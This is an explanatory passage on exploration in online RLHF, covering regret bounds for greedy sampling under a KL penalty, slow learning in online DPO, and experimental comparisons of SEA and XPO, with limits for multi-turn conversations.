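*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* tests whether a learner needs posterior sampling or optimism. Its greedy learner adopts the policy that maximises the penalised objective under the current estimate, and the learner's regret grows only as log T.

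The penalty makes this possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for the best policy implies that

$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} \le e^{1/\beta}$$

for every policy the learner might adopt. It therefore never stops trying any response that the reference policy writes. With β = 1, it writes each one at least 37% as often as the reference policy does, even if it currently thinks the response is bad.

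The penalty also explains why regret grows so slowly. Near the best penalised policy, an error in the estimated rewards causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. If errors shrink as 1/√t, the losses shrink as 1/t and add up to about 14 units over a million rounds, compared with about 2,000 if they were proportional to the errors.

The theorem requires a finite set of models that contains the true one, although standard arguments extend it to infinite sets. The theorem's main limitation is a factor of e^(1/β) in the regret bound. This factor is about 2.7 for β = 1, 22,000 for β = 0.1, and 3 × 10⁴³ for β = 0.01.

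Online DPO samples both responses from its current policy and doesn't explore deliberately. Xie and colleagues prove that it can therefore learn very slowly when the penalty for departing from the reference policy is weak. Even with only two possible responses, it can fail to find a good policy for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is the strength of the penalty, if the reference policy rarely writes the better response. This is about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005.

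The two results agree because a strong penalty also changes which policy is optimal. Suppose the reference policy writes an excellent response once in a million times. With β = 0.1, even the best penalised policy writes it at most 2.2% of the time, so a learner that never discovers it loses little. With β = 0.05, the best policy could write it more than 99% of the time, but a greedy learner that can't infer the response's quality from other responses might need about a million samples to see it once.

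*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* ran simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, where the theorem is most favourable. Greedy and optimistic learners had similar regret, though the optimistic ones did slightly better as training went on.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a stronger result for an easier measure. This measure counts only the loss from using the response that the learned reward model ranks highest, and ignores the loss from random responses generated to collect labels. The expected total loss stays bounded however long the learner runs, because once it has enough data, its chance of ranking the wrong response first falls exponentially. For example, if the expected loss in round t were e^(−0.01t), the total would never exceed about 100.

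This result requires the best response to beat every other possible response by a fixed margin in every reward model that the learner considers. That is a strong assumption for text, where "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" are different responses to the question about the comment, but a rater would have little reason to prefer one over the other. Kang argues that the margin should reflect differences that users can notice, which would require treating such responses as the same.

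Exploration may still help in practice despite both theorems. They describe how regret grows over time, and one method may need ten times as many labels as another with the same growth rate. The theorems also don't cover the online training in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, where the penalty pulls the policy towards a running average of its own recent versions instead of a fixed reference. The policy can therefore drift far from the starting model, and the limits on π/π_ref no longer hold.

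### Sampling against optimism, and longer conversations

Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by reproducing XPO in the same training system as SEA, with the same starting models and the DPO loss. SEA learned faster at all three model sizes. XPO did slightly better than ordinary online training for the 1-billion-parameter model but worse for the two larger ones.

SEA performed best with both raters, but the ranking of the other methods depended on the rater. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reward model with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model whose choices were less predictable, XPO ended up better than ordinary online training. APL, which selects pairs using DPO's implied rewards, had learned quickly with the reward model but finished below ordinary online training with GPT-4o mini.

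SEA's lead over XPO can't be due to posterior sampling alone. SEA trains on extra labels from its ensemble and chooses responses from a set of candidates, while XPO uses responses sampled directly from its policies. SEA also keeps a separate reward model, which XPO lacks. A fairer test would give an optimistic learner the same ensemble and candidates.

All four sets of language-model experiments compare single responses, so they don't test exploration over a sequence of decisions. In a conversation, the user's replies are transitions that the model can't predict exactly. A clarifying question may look worse than an immediate answer but lead to a better result two turns later. A learner that scores each response separately may stop asking such questions before it has data showing that they help.

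XPO's derivation fails when the user can reply to the same message in different ways. Suppose the model's messages are the same in two conversations, but the user's final reply expresses satisfaction in one and annoyance in the other. DPO calculates the implied reward from the probabilities of the model's messages, so it gives both conversations the same reward, even if a rater prefers one of them. Xie and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to deterministic transitions.

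A reward ensemble can score whole conversations, but alternative conversations are harder to generate than alternative responses. For a single response, the learner can generate 16 candidates and show the rater only two. To see how 16 different messages would affect the rest of a conversation, it would need a separate user for each or a good simulator. Asghari and colleagues suggest adding a model that predicts the rewards that follow each message, and they leave conversations and AI agents to future work.
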